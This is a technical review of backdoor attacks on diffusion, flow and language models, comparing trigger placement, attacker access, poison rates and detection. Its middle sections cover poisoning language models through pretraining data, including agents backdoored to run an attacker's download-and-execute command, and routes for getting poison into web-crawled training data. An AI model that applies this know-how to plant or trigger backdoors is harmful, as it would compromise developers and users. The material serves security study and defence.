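The most direct published criticism concerns the second kind of access. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers cannot reach the starting noise of a model running on a victim's machine, so noise-trigger attacks have "little practical value", however well hidden the trigger. They would take such a backdoor seriously only if it could be triggered naturally at a rate the attacker controls. With the faint uniform trigger in the earlier example, only about 3 in 100,000 ordinary draws would pass for triggered ones, so most victims would never see the target.

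An attacker who can replace the noise on someone else's computer is already running code there, and could replace the finished picture instead. The backdoor still offers some concealment, since altered noise looks less suspicious than a stored copy of the target, but this benefit is smaller than one might expect from the success rates.

Aiken and colleagues had a reason to stress the weaknesses of earlier attacks, because they were introducing their own. Their attack needs no trigger in the starting noise and targets people who train classifiers on generated pictures of traffic signs. However, their attacker still collects the data, trains the generator and uploads it to a hosting site, so the attack depends on control of the training as much as earlier attacks did.

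### The same derivation with cross-entropy

The ideal velocity field can hold a clean and a triggered mapping because squared error drives the network to a conditional mean. Cross-entropy has a similar effect on classifiers and language models. Let s(y | x) be the share of training examples with input x that have the label y. The expected loss at x is

−Σ_y s(y | x) · log p_θ(y | x) = H(s) + KL(s ‖ p_θ)

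Here H(s) is the entropy of the labels, which the network cannot change. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative and equals zero only when they are the same. The loss is therefore smallest when p_θ(y | x) = s(y | x), so the ideal network reproduces the conditional distribution in its training data. If some of the examples are poisoned, that distribution is

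s(y | x) = (1 − w) · s_clean(y | x) + w · s_trig(y | x)

where w is the probability that an example with input x is a poisoned one. The velocity field divides in the same way. Any model that fits a conditional distribution or a conditional mean can hold a second mapping wherever the input reveals which mapping applies, so this ability does not make flow models special.

In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token. If a trigger phrase occurs in 250 poisoned documents and one honest document, then w right after the phrase is 250/251, or 99.6%. The millions of other documents don't count because they don't contain the phrase. By this measure, text is an easier place for a trigger than Gaussian noise, because a rare phrase separates the two mappings almost perfectly, while a faint pattern in the noise always overlaps somewhat with ordinary noise.

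The calculation also suggests why the number of poisoned documents might matter more than their share of the data, but it can't explain how many an attacker needs, because that depends on how real networks learn. For a phrase that appears nowhere else, the ideal network would learn the backdoor from a single document, yet Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few.

The two losses do differ when w is near one half. A language model then samples one of the two behaviours, while a velocity field moves the point in an averaged direction and later steps determine where it ends up.

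### What data alone does to autoregressive models

If access matters most, the models most exposed to outsiders should be those that can pick up a trigger from ordinary training data. Autoregressive language models can, and the evidence on them is extensive. Across 72 training runs, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, up to 13 billion parameters. The models were usually trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Even so, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 at every size, four times the increase they counted as success.

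The pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where customers upload examples and OpenAI runs the training.

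Because the backdoor in the models trained from scratch only made them output gibberish, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for leaking data. Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

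Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a computer. They wanted a trigger to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They used two triggers, a rare string of characters and a file path containing a company's name.

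At the 0.1% rate, the largest agent produced the command on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so a single attempt succeeds less often. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. With the file path, success rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest agent to 92.7% for the largest. So a backdoor can survive clean training and produce a harmful action, although it took far more than 250 documents. By Hu and colleagues' figures, 0.1% of the tokens is about half a million documents. When they used only 2,500 documents, success with the rare string fell from 20.0% to 1.4% of prompts, in one run at each rate.

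Poisoned text also has to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a public web page would do so. They simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to clean web text. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance of success per page attempted. Getting 250 documents into the data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated commenting.

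They also found obstacles to poisoning. Developers can remove gibberish poison by having a language model rewrite the training text. In a separate experiment, they planted a preference for one brand over another, and later clean training weakened it more in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, but they planted a response to a trigger rather than a general preference.

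Small numbers of poisoned examples have also worked in other fine-tuning studies. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned samples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave a success rate above 90%. But results vary with the model and the target. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor for steering sentiment worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed in those with 7 and 70 billion. According to *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), plain triggers at a fixed share of the data worked reliably only in the smallest model tested, which had 0.5 billion parameters.

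These exceptions suggest that no single number of poisoned documents is enough to backdoor every model. The comparison with noise triggers still holds, because researchers have repeatedly backdoored autoregressive models by changing only the training text, whereas poisoned data alone cannot plant a trigger in a generator's starting noise.

### Access by model family

The table lists the access an attacker needs for each kind of model. Where it gives poisoned data as one option, an attack through poisoned data alone is possible in principle, but published attacks may assume more access.

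| Model | Where the trigger sits | Who supplies that input in training | Who supplies it in use | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | The picture | Contributors to the data set | Anyone who can show the model a picture | Poisoned data and a triggered picture |
| Autoregressive language model | The text the model reads | Authors of the training text | The user, or authors of pages the model reads | Poisoned text, and sometimes nothing more |
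| Masked diffusion language model | The prompt | Authors of the training text | The user, or authors of pages the model reads | Poisoned text or control of training |
| Diffusion or flow image generator, noise trigger | The starting noise | The training software | The sampling software | Control of training and of the noise in use |
| Diffusion or flow image generator, condition trigger | The text prompt | Authors of the captions | The user | Poisoned pictures and captions, or control of training or weights |
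| Diffusion model that processes a supplied picture | That picture | The data set or the training software | Whoever submits the picture | Control of training, or poisoned fine-tuning data |
| Flow matching robot policy | The camera image | Whoever records the demonstrations | Anyone who can put an object in view | Poisoned demonstrations or control of training, and an object in the scene |

A flow matching network can be an image generator or a robot policy, and an image generator's trigger can be in the noise or the prompt. The loss is the same in all these cases, but the access an attacker needs differs greatly. However, a model's design determines which inputs it has. An autoregressive model has only its text, which is the input outsiders can most easily reach.

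The objection about noise does not apply to diffusion models that process a supplied picture. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) concerns models used as defensive tools, where the trigger is in the submitted picture. An outsider can submit that picture without tampering with the random noise. One variant of the attack poisons only a small fraction of the victim's fine-tuning data.

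### Replies to the access argument

One reply is that a backdoored generator can do more damage than a backdoored classifier, which can only give a wrong label from a limited set. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five kinds of target for diffusion models: a fixed image, a patch, an added object, a replaced object and a change of style. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a generator whose pictures match the user's prompts but contain hidden triggers, which then backdoor classifiers trained on those pictures. For a robot, the target could be a movement. These examples concern how much harm a successful attack does, not how easily an attacker succeeds. Autoregressive models also have a wide range of targets. Backdoored agents, for example, have issued an attacker's command.

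Another reply is that nobody inspects starting noise, whereas a person might notice an odd phrase in a prompt. Software currently draws the noise, uses it once and usually throws it away without anyone looking, but noise is unusually easy for software to check because its correct distribution is known. If a trigger adds 0.1 to each of the 3,072 numbers in the noise for a small picture, their average moves from about 0 to about 0.1. Chance alone would typically move it by only 0.018, so the average would expose this trigger. Less regular patterns would need a better test. *DisDet* reports a measurable difference between clean noise and the Hello Kitty noise of earlier attacks.

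Some attackers might not need to set the noise themselves. Truong and colleagues suggest that someone could backdoor an organisation's model and publish the trigger, so that anyone could make the model produce offensive pictures. The organisation would be the victim, and users would willingly supply the noise. If users can choose the starting noise, as they can with a downloaded model, this answers the objection by Aiken and colleagues.

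The best reply is that an attacker can realistically control training. Chou and colleagues observe that developers commonly start from models published by strangers, because training from scratch is expensive. Their example is Waifu Diffusion, which a third party fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion. An attacker could fine-tune a clean model in the same way and release the result. But people also download classifiers and language models from strangers, so this reply does not make flow models more natural targets. An attacker who controls training also has no control over the noise once the victim is running the model.

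### The points in dispute

Qi and Xu argue that a flow model is quicker to attack than a diffusion model because it can connect any two distributions. Those who think the attacker's access matters more argue that either model will learn the trigger once the attacker controls training, and that any difference in speed matters little.

The two views also lead to different predictions about an attacker who can only add training examples. If flow models are natural targets, this attacker should do better against them than against diffusion models that take the same inputs. If access matters more, the two kinds of model should be about equally vulnerable, and success should depend mainly on whether the trigger is in an input that the data set supplies.

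The third disagreement is over who can trigger the backdoor once the model is in use. Qi and Xu assume the attacker can change the starting noise, but Aiken and colleagues consider that unrealistic when the model runs on a victim's machine. Triggers in prompts or camera images avoid this problem because outsiders can often influence those inputs.

The last disagreement is about detection. The attacker has an advantage because people do not look at starting noise, and the ordinary sampling code of a backdoored flow model shows no sign of the backdoor. But software can compare the noise with a known distribution, which is not possible for prompts or photographs. A defender who has only the finished model and has never seen a triggered input can't make that comparison, and has to look for the backdoor in the model itself.

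## How easily noise triggers are learned

In their claim, Qi and Xu compare flow models with other generators, which researchers have been attacking for longer. Salem and colleagues attacked GANs and autoencoders (networks that compress a picture and rebuild it) in *BAAAN* (2020). Rawat, Levacher and Sinn attacked GANs in *The Devil Is in the GAN* (2022), and Wang and Kantarcioglu attacked consistency models in 2024. A GAN's generator takes noise and returns a picture, so an attacker can train it directly on noise containing the trigger, paired with the target picture.

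Diffusion models lack these explicit pairs. Chen and colleagues point out that the diffusion loss never matches a starting noise with a finished image, because the network is trained only on mixtures of the two. The attacker has to design a second set of mixtures that leads from the target to the triggered noise. How much rectified flow's explicit pairs help an attacker depends on how easily a diffusion model learns a trigger once those mixtures have been designed.

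### One formula for several attacks

Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, extended BadDiffusion to other noise schedules and samplers. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, write the noising process of BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion in a common form:

x_t = a(t) · x_0 + b(t) · ε + c(t) · δ

Here x_0 is the target, ε is Gaussian noise and δ is the trigger. Clean training uses the same formula with an ordinary image as x_0 and with c = 0. For triggered examples, a falls towards 0 while b and c rise, so the process begins at the target and ends in noise that contains the trigger. The attacks differ in their coefficients, and TrojFlow, Qi and Xu's attack on rectified flow, fits the same pattern:

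| Attack | Target, a | Noise, b | Trigger, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | √ᾱ_t | √(1 − ᾱ_t) | 1 − √ᾱ_t |
| TrojDiff, blended trigger | √ᾱ_t | γ · √(1 − ᾱ_t) | (1 − γ) · √(1 − ᾱ_t) |
| VillanDiffusion | the model's own schedule | the model's own schedule | a schedule derived to match |
| TrojFlow, blended trigger | 1 − t | γ · t | (1 − γ) · t |

The number γ is the weight of the ordinary noise in the blend, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.6 in their main experiments. At the step where ᾱ_t = 0.25, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff both give the target a weight of 0.5. BadDiffusion gives the noise a weight of 0.87 and the trigger a weight of 0.5, while TrojDiff uses 0.52 for the noise and 0.35 for the trigger.

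The formula does not show that BadDiffusion's training differs from the attack itself. During training, δ is an ordinary training picture with the trigger stamped on it, but the attacker later adds only the trigger to the starting noise, so the network has to generalise from one to the other. When Chou and colleagues attacked another type of diffusion model in 2023, they added bare triggers to the training data so that the backdoor would also work without a picture behind the trigger.

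### Removing the trigger during generation

Generation has to remove the trigger along with the noise, or the trigger would show in the finished picture. TrojDiff uses a modified sampler to do this. BadDiffusion trains the network to include some of the trigger in its noise estimate, so the ordinary DDPM sampler subtracts the trigger too.

Chou and colleagues' backdoor works only with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. With a stop-sign trigger and 10% of the training data poisoned, they measured a mean squared error of 0.0095 between output and target with the DDPM sampler. With DDIM, the error was 0.128, not much better than a clean model's 0.148.

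The VillanDiffusion paper traces the failure to a factor of two. A sampler that adds fresh noise applies the network's noise estimate at full weight. A deterministic one, such as DDIM, applies the estimate at half weight. Both remove ordinary noise at the right pace, but the trigger is a fixed pattern that no fresh noise replenishes. BadDiffusion trains the network to add k · δ to its estimate, with

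k = √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 + √α_t) ≈ ½ · √(1 − ᾱ_t)

The approximation holds because α_t, the single-step factor, is very close to 1. The resulting amount is right for the DDPM sampler, but a deterministic sampler needs about twice as much, so it removes BadDiffusion's trigger at only half the necessary rate.

VillanDiffusion's loss has a setting for each type of sampler. With the same trigger, target and poison share, the DDIM error fell to 0.025, and at a 20% share it was 0.0007. These models trained for twice as many passes through the data as BadDiffusion's, which may explain part of the improvement. Chou and colleagues also ran the attack with several other standard samplers, all unmodified.

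A backdoored diffusion model has therefore been able to run on an ordinary deterministic sampler since 2023, a year and a half before Qi and Xu presented the unchanged solver as an advantage of flow models. Flow models still give the attacker a smaller advantage, because rectified flow normally uses a deterministic solver, while someone attacking a diffusion model has to anticipate whether the victim's sampler will add noise.

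### How many triggered examples a model needs

Chou and colleagues tested BadDiffusion by fine-tuning a clean CIFAR-10 model for 50 passes through the data, using each combination of two triggers and five target pictures. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the error across the ten combinations was still 30% to 68% of the clean model's error, compared with 1% to 6% when 10% was poisoned. These results seem to contradict their conclusion that poisoning 5% is enough in most settings.

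Even these errors may make the attack look more successful than it was. When Truong and Le reran older attacks at low poisoning rates, the failed models produced black images with stray artefacts, and these images had a misleadingly low error. This may also explain TrojDiff's odd success rate of 0% after 20,000 training steps.

The 5% figure does hold for longer training. When Chou and colleagues trained a model from scratch for 400 passes at a 5% share, the error was below 0.0001 for both targets they tried. This suggests the number of triggered examples a model trains on matters more than their share of the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a 5% share supplies 2,500 triggered examples per pass. The table uses this count for BadDiffusion's results with a grey square as the trigger.

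| Triggered examples seen | Poison share and passes | Error, hat as target | Error, corner square as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | clean model | 0.241 | 0.106 |
| 100,000 | 5%, 40 passes | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| 100,000 | 20%, 10 passes | 0.084 | 0.076 |
| 500,000 | 20%, 50 passes | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| 500,000 | 50%, 20 passes | 0.00004 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 5%, 400 passes, from scratch | 0.000003 | 0.00005 |

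For the hat, equal counts give similar errors even when the poison share differs by a factor of four. The match is rougher for the corner square at 500,000 examples, so the error doesn't depend on the count alone. The count is still a better unit than training steps for comparing attacks.

The effect on ordinary pictures is harder to judge. At a 10% share, BadDiffusion's FID was between 7.4 and 11.0, compared with 14.83 for the clean model it started from (lower is better). The improvement probably came from the extra training rather than the attack. A clean model with the same extra training would show whether it did, but Chou and colleagues report an FID of 28.59 for theirs and describe it as better than the starting model. That FID is worse than 14.83, so either the figure or the description must be wrong.

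TrojDiff compares its attack with a usable control and finds little loss of image quality. Besides horses, Chen and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 model produce handwritten eights, which do not occur in its training data. The attack succeeded at least 99.3% of the time with the DDPM sampler, and the FID was at most 0.21 above the control's. On CelebA, the target was a class of smiling faces with heavy make-up and slightly open mouths. The blended trigger succeeded 96.9% of the time, and the FID was 5.44, against 5.88 for the control. The classifier used to judge success recognised only 89.6% of genuine test photographs of that class, so the generated faces were more typical of the class than real ones. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the training data was poisoned overall, so these results can't be compared with BadDiffusion's by poisoning rate.

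VillanDiffusion harmed ordinary pictures more on CelebA-HQ, a harder data set of portraits at 256 × 256 pixels. Chou and colleagues needed to poison 20% of the training data to get a working backdoor, and the FID rose by 25% to 85%. They expect longer training to reduce the increase but did not demonstrate this.

### Faint triggers and fixed ones

The calculation of w, the probability that a point came from a triggered pair, implies that an ideal network can recognise even a faint trigger. But when Chen and colleagues weakened the trigger in TrojDiff by raising γ from 0.6 to 0.9, which makes the noise nine parts ordinary to one part trigger, the success rate of the horse attack fell from 90.1% to 83.4% with DDPM and from 87.3% to 79.1% with DDIM. They attribute this to the two kinds of noise overlapping too much for the model to tell them apart.

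For an ideal network the overlap would be negligible. Blending at γ = 0.9 reduces the standard deviation of each number in the noise from 1 to 0.9. For two Gaussians with the same mean, the average evidence from one number is

½ · (0.9² − 1 − log 0.9²) ≈ 0.0104

Over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, this comes to about 32, roughly twice the log ratio for the faint uniform trigger in the earlier example. The shift towards the Hello Kitty picture adds to this evidence. The drop in success is therefore probably due to what the trained network failed to learn, since the evidence is spread thinly over thousands of numbers and the network apparently did not use all of it.

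Removing all randomness from the trigger also weakens the attack. TrojDiff's white square normally keeps a tenth of the ordinary noise. When Chen and colleagues made it completely white, the share of generated eights that fell within the range of real ones dropped from 75.3% to 40.1%. With a single picture as the target, the error rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024. Chen and colleagues reason that the model cannot turn identical pixels into varied ones, and a grey patch remained in the corner of the generated eights. This explanation fits the eights better than the single picture, because producing one fixed picture requires no variety.

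### Choosing a trigger that suits the model

All these attacks began with an arbitrary trigger, such as a stop sign or a cartoon cat. Truong and Le noticed that models learned some triggers much more easily than others, even when training was otherwise identical. Any trigger pushes a clean model's output away from ordinary pictures, and by chance some push it towards the target. Before training the backdoor, TooBad therefore searches for a trigger that already makes the clean model's output resemble the target, so that training has less to change.

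Truong and Le compared it with VillanDiffusion and with UIBDiffusion, a 2025 attack that derives its trigger from an image classifier. All three attacked the same kind of diffusion model on CIFAR-10, with a picture of a hat as the target:

| Poison share | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

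At a 5% share, TooBad came close to 100% within five passes through the data, after about 12,500 triggered examples. BadDiffusion's error was still around a third of the clean model's after 100,000 triggered examples. The search for the trigger took about five minutes, compared with two hours for a full run of backdoor training. TooBad's models also had the lowest FID of the three. Truong and Le ran the rival attacks themselves and had little reason to tune them as carefully as their own. However, VillanDiffusion's 96% at a 10% share agrees with the original paper's result, so the rerun does not look unfair.

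Results were similar for targets other than the hat. At a 0.2% share, TooBad succeeded 66% of the time with a cat as the target and 63% with a stop sign. At 5%, it succeeded 99% of the time with either.

Truong and Le argue that the low poison share makes these attacks a realistic risk rather than a theoretical one, since attackers can usually poison only a small part of the training data. But their attacker fine-tunes the model before publishing it, so they can choose any poison share. A low share saves training time and may protect the quality of ordinary pictures, but like BadDiffusion's 5%, it doesn't help an outsider who can only add data. VillanDiffusion states more broadly that traditional data poisoning does not work on diffusion models, which is true for triggers in the starting noise but not for all triggers.

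### Patterns that nobody planted

Experiments without an attacker suggest why diffusion models learn noise triggers so readily. In *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, Deng, Ye and Guo (2026) asked whether a model would learn regularities in training noise that was not truly random. They replaced the usual random numbers with sequences generated by simple rules. One rule multiplies a number x by 1 − x and then by 3.9 to get the next number. They adjusted the sequences so that the individual values followed a bell curve and only their order could distinguish them from random noise.

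In their most informative test, Deng and colleagues also replaced the images with independent random numbers between −1 and 1. The images then contained nothing to learn, so any unusually low loss had to come from the noise. With independent noise, even the best possible network has some loss, because it receives only a mixture of image and noise. The image part of each value lies between −a and a, so a given mixture confines the noise to a range of width 2a/b, and the best guess is the average noise within that range. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.87, for example, the range is about 1.15 wide and the remaining squared error is about 0.1. Averaged over all 1,000 noise levels, the minimum loss is 0.184.

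Models trained and tested on independent noise came close to this limit, with losses of 0.1874 for MNIST-sized inputs and 0.1873 for CIFAR-10-sized inputs. Training on the patterned sequences could bring the loss below 0.184, which a network can do only by using the pattern. When Deng and colleagues tested these models on independent noise, the loss rose above 0.184. A model trained on independent noise stayed near the limit on both kinds of noise, so the patterned noise was not simply easier to predict.

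Shuffling the patterned sequences kept every value but destroyed the order. Most of the reduction in loss disappeared, and the models again behaved much like those trained on independent noise, so the networks had learned how the values were arranged. In one run with real CIFAR-10 images, the network seems to have learned the particular stretch of the sequence it trained on. Its loss was 0.022 on that stretch and 0.048 on another stretch generated by the same rule.

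Models trained on patterned noise also produced poor images from ordinary starting noise and better ones when the starting noise followed the training pattern. The pattern worked somewhat like an accidental noise trigger, although a backdoored model is supposed to work well on ordinary noise too. The evidence for this effect is a set of sample images, without measurements of their quality.

Deng and colleagues interpret TrojDiff the same way. The trigger is a pattern in the noise that always occurs with the target, so a network can lower its loss by using it as a cue. This interpretation is plausible, but they ran no backdoor experiment, and they caution that TrojDiff's results do not show how the network divides its learning between the trigger and the target. Their models were also small. Their experiments do show that a network can learn to exploit patterns in its noise from the ordinary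 diffusion loss alone.

The same should be true of flow models, though Deng and colleagues did not test any. Rearranging the straight-line formula gives the velocity in terms of the noise:

x_1 − x_0 = (x_1 − x_t) / (1 − t)

The network receives x_t and t as inputs, so anything that helps it identify the noise x_1 also helps it predict the velocity. Using patterns in the noise can therefore lower a rectified flow's training loss, just as it can for a diffusion model.

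### Comparing kinds of model

Some kinds of diffusion model appear harder to backdoor than others. A standard diffusion model shrinks the image as it adds noise. A score-based model such as NCSN leaves the image at full strength and adds noise until it hides the image. On CIFAR-10, Truong and Le report that TooBad succeeded 68% of the time on a standard model with a 0.2% poison share. On NCSN it needed a 25% share, 125 times as much, to reach 69%. This may be because noise strong enough to hide a full-strength image also hides a trigger of similar size. But the two models differ in other ways, and nobody has isolated the effect of this difference.

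Results from different teams are less reliable. Chou and colleagues reported a successful VillanDiffusion attack at a 70% share on a latent diffusion model, which runs the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image. They used the CelebA-HQ data set, with a stop sign as the trigger and a hat as the target. When Truong and Le ran VillanDiffusion on the same kind of model and data set, it succeeded 76% of the time at a 10% share. The training setup can evidently change the required share severalfold even when the attack and the kind of model stay the same.

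None of these studies attacked a flow model, so the evidence still contains no comparison of flow and diffusion models under equal conditions. TooBad also makes such a comparison harder to design. Qi and Xu used the same Hello Kitty trigger as TrojDiff, but sharing a trigger doesn't make the conditions equal if a trigger can suit one model better than another by chance. A fair test would need many triggers, or a separate search for the best trigger for each model.

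Counting triggered examples still allows a rough comparison. Qi and Xu's flow model needed 10,000 to 15,000 steps to learn a single target picture, which would be more than a million triggered pairs at a batch size of 128, the size used for BadDiffusion and TooBad. TooBad taught a diffusion model a single picture with about 12,500 triggered examples. This shows that a diffusion model can learn a noise trigger very quickly, and that the choice of trigger can affect learning speed more than the difference Qi and Xu attribute to the model. It does not show that diffusion models are easier to attack, because the triggers were different and TooBad's was chosen to be easy to learn.

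## What poisoned training data alone can do

An attacker who can only add training examples cannot plant a noise trigger, because the training software draws the noise. But captions come from the data set, so the attacker can pair chosen words with any image and plant a trigger that users may later type into the finished model. Most experiments with this kind of attack have used text-to-image diffusion models, but the reason it works applies equally to flow models.

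### How a caption can carry a trigger

A text-to-image model receives the caption c as an input, next to the noisy picture and the time. The ideal velocity field of a flow model then averages only over training pairs with that caption:

v*(x, t, c) = E[x_1 − x_0 | x_t = x, c]

At t = 1 the ideal velocity is therefore x minus the average training picture for that caption. An ideal diffusion network averages the noise over the same pairs. For both kinds of model, the weight of the poisoned pairs at the start of generation depends only on how many of the caption's examples the attacker supplied:

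w(c) = n_poison(c) / [n_poison(c) + n_clean(c)]

Suppose an attacker adds 100 image-caption pairs whose captions all consist of the same made-up word. Nobody else uses the word, so the attacker's share of the pairs with that caption, w, is 100%, and any starting noise leads to the attacker's pictures. If the attacker instead puts those 100 pictures under a caption that already has 900 clean ones, w is 10%, and an ideal model would show the attacker's pictures a tenth of the time to everyone who types that caption.

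The made-up word is a backdoor trigger, while the shared caption changes a concept for all users. The two differ in degree, depending on how often ordinary users type the words.

Memorisation can also create a backdoor. If only a few training pairs share a caption, the ideal network reproduces one of their pictures whenever it receives that caption. Real networks can come close to this when they have little training data, as Bertrand and colleagues found with a flow model trained on ten images. But a real network applies what it learns from one caption to similar ones, so the formula for w is only a rough guide.

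### Stamped pictures with false captions

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) poisoned diffusion models in the same way that *BadNets* poisoned classifiers, without changing the loss, the noise or the sampler. For a target class such as garbage trucks, they stamped a small black-and-white square or a faint Hello Kitty on pictures of other things and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". They left the pictures of actual garbage trucks unstamped.

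Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on two small datasets, ImageNette (ten classes) and Caltech15 (15 classes of 200 pictures each). They also trained a smaller diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10. They poisoned between 1% and 20% of the data.

When 10% of the training data is poisoned, the poisoned share under the target caption is much higher, because all the poisoned pictures get that caption. In Caltech15, this puts 280 stamped pictures of other things alongside 200 genuine pictures of the target class, binoculars. The table compares the share of mislabeled pictures under the target caption with what the models generated from that caption. The third column follows from Pan and colleagues' formula and assumes that ImageNette's classes are equally large.

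| Training set | Poison share | False pictures under the target caption | Generated: wrong object with stamp | Generated: right object with stamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

An ideal network would generate the wrong object as often as it appeared with the caption in the training data. The ImageNette models came close to this rate, and the Caltech15 models exceeded it by about 12 percentage points. The real models also often generated the right object with a stamp, which an ideal network would never do because the training data contained no such picture. This suggests that they learned to associate the caption with the stamp separately from the object.

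Pan and colleagues call the surplus of stamps "trigger amplification". Part of the cause is probably guidance, a standard technique in which the sampler runs the network with and without the caption and exaggerates the difference. The stamp occurs only with the target caption, so guidance exaggerates it too. Pan and colleagues found that stronger guidance increased the number of stamps.

The poisoned models worked normally on other captions. At a 10% share, FID was at most 0.14 higher than for a clean model, and in several cases it was lower.

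Two variations separate the effects of the stamp and the caption. False captions without a stamp led the model to generate wrong objects, also without stamps. When the training images instead had correct captions, a stamp, and slight distortions designed to mislead a classifier, the generated pictures had stamps but always showed the right object. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is hard to plant a backdoor in a diffusion model with this second kind of attack.

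The stamp that Pan and colleagues call a trigger appears in the model's output, and the plain caption alone can produce it. Anyone who asks for a garbage truck, including a developer testing the model, may get a stamped picture of something else. Because the attack changes the concept for every user, it is not a true backdoor.

When only a little of the training data is poisoned, the poisoned generator can even help a defender. With 1% of ImageNette poisoned, most of the stamped pictures generated from the target caption showed the object it named. The black-and-white square fooled a classifier trained on the original poisoned data 87.1% of the time. It fooled a classifier trained on the generator's pictures only 0.65% of the time, though that classifier was slightly less accurate on clean pictures. With 5% poisoned, the protection was much weaker, and the square fooled the classifier trained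 on generated pictures 55.6% of the time.

Lin and colleagues retested the attack with longer and more varied prompts. With 850 poisoned images, it succeeded 34.1% of the time, which they take as a sign that such poisoning is less effective in practice. But the model's FID was 105.2, and it rendered only 19.5% of the details in ordinary prompts correctly. The model had lost much of its general ability, so the retest is weak evidence of how well a competently trained model would learn from the poisoned images.

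### Hidden triggers in captions

In a real attack, a trigger placed in the prompt must be something that ordinary users do not type. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) used an invisible character at the start of the prompt. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 to respond to it by placing a small picture in the corner of the image, replacing one object with another, or changing the style.

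| Target | Success rate | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|
| A picture in the corner | 88.5% to 98.8% | +0.03 to +0.47 |
| A replaced object | 65.8% to 73.0% | −0.22 to −0.02 |
| A changed style | 60.1% to 75.7% | +0.16 to +0.28 |

Replacing dogs with cats took 500 pairs of pictures and captions, 250 of each animal. The backdoor also turned a "puppy" into a kitten, although that word did not appear in the backdoor training, so the model had learned more than to substitute one word for another.

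Despite the title, this is a training-control attack. Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the training, and they use a loss with two parts:

L = λ · L_trigger + (1 − λ) · L_keep

The second part of the loss penalises the model for departing from a frozen clean copy on ordinary captions, and a contributor of data cannot add it. For the corner picture, the first part is the usual diffusion loss on pairs with the trigger in the caption and the corner picture in the image. A contributor could supply those pairs. For objects and styles, the first part also trains the model to copy the frozen model's response to a different caption, which again requires control of training.

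Zhai and colleagues tested how much the extra loss matters for the corner picture. When they used only the ordinary loss on partly poisoned data, the backdoor still formed, and the corner of the generated images came closer to the target as the share of poisoned data rose. Adding the extra loss made the match closer and improved the FID. This comparison is the closest their work comes to a data-only attack, and it suggests that controlling the training makes the backdoor cleaner but is not essential.

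Pan and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, using the 500 pairs that Zhai and colleagues had released, and found moderate differences. Both attacks aimed to produce a picture of a cat with a patch in it. With 10% of the data poisoned, the patch appeared in 38.4% of images from the altered loss with its hidden trigger, and in 24.8% of images from data poisoning with a plain caption. With 50% poisoned, the figures were 87.6% and 76.0%. The altered loss also gave a lower FID, about 13 against 15.

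Control over training helps an attacker more with making the backdoor respond only to the full trigger. When Zhai and colleagues used the everyday phrase "I love diffusion" as the trigger, ordinary training produced a backdoor that also responded to parts of the phrase, and they had to change the second part of the loss to stop this. An attacker who can only add data might get a similar result by adding harmless pairs that contain parts of the phrase, but Zhai and colleagues did not test this.

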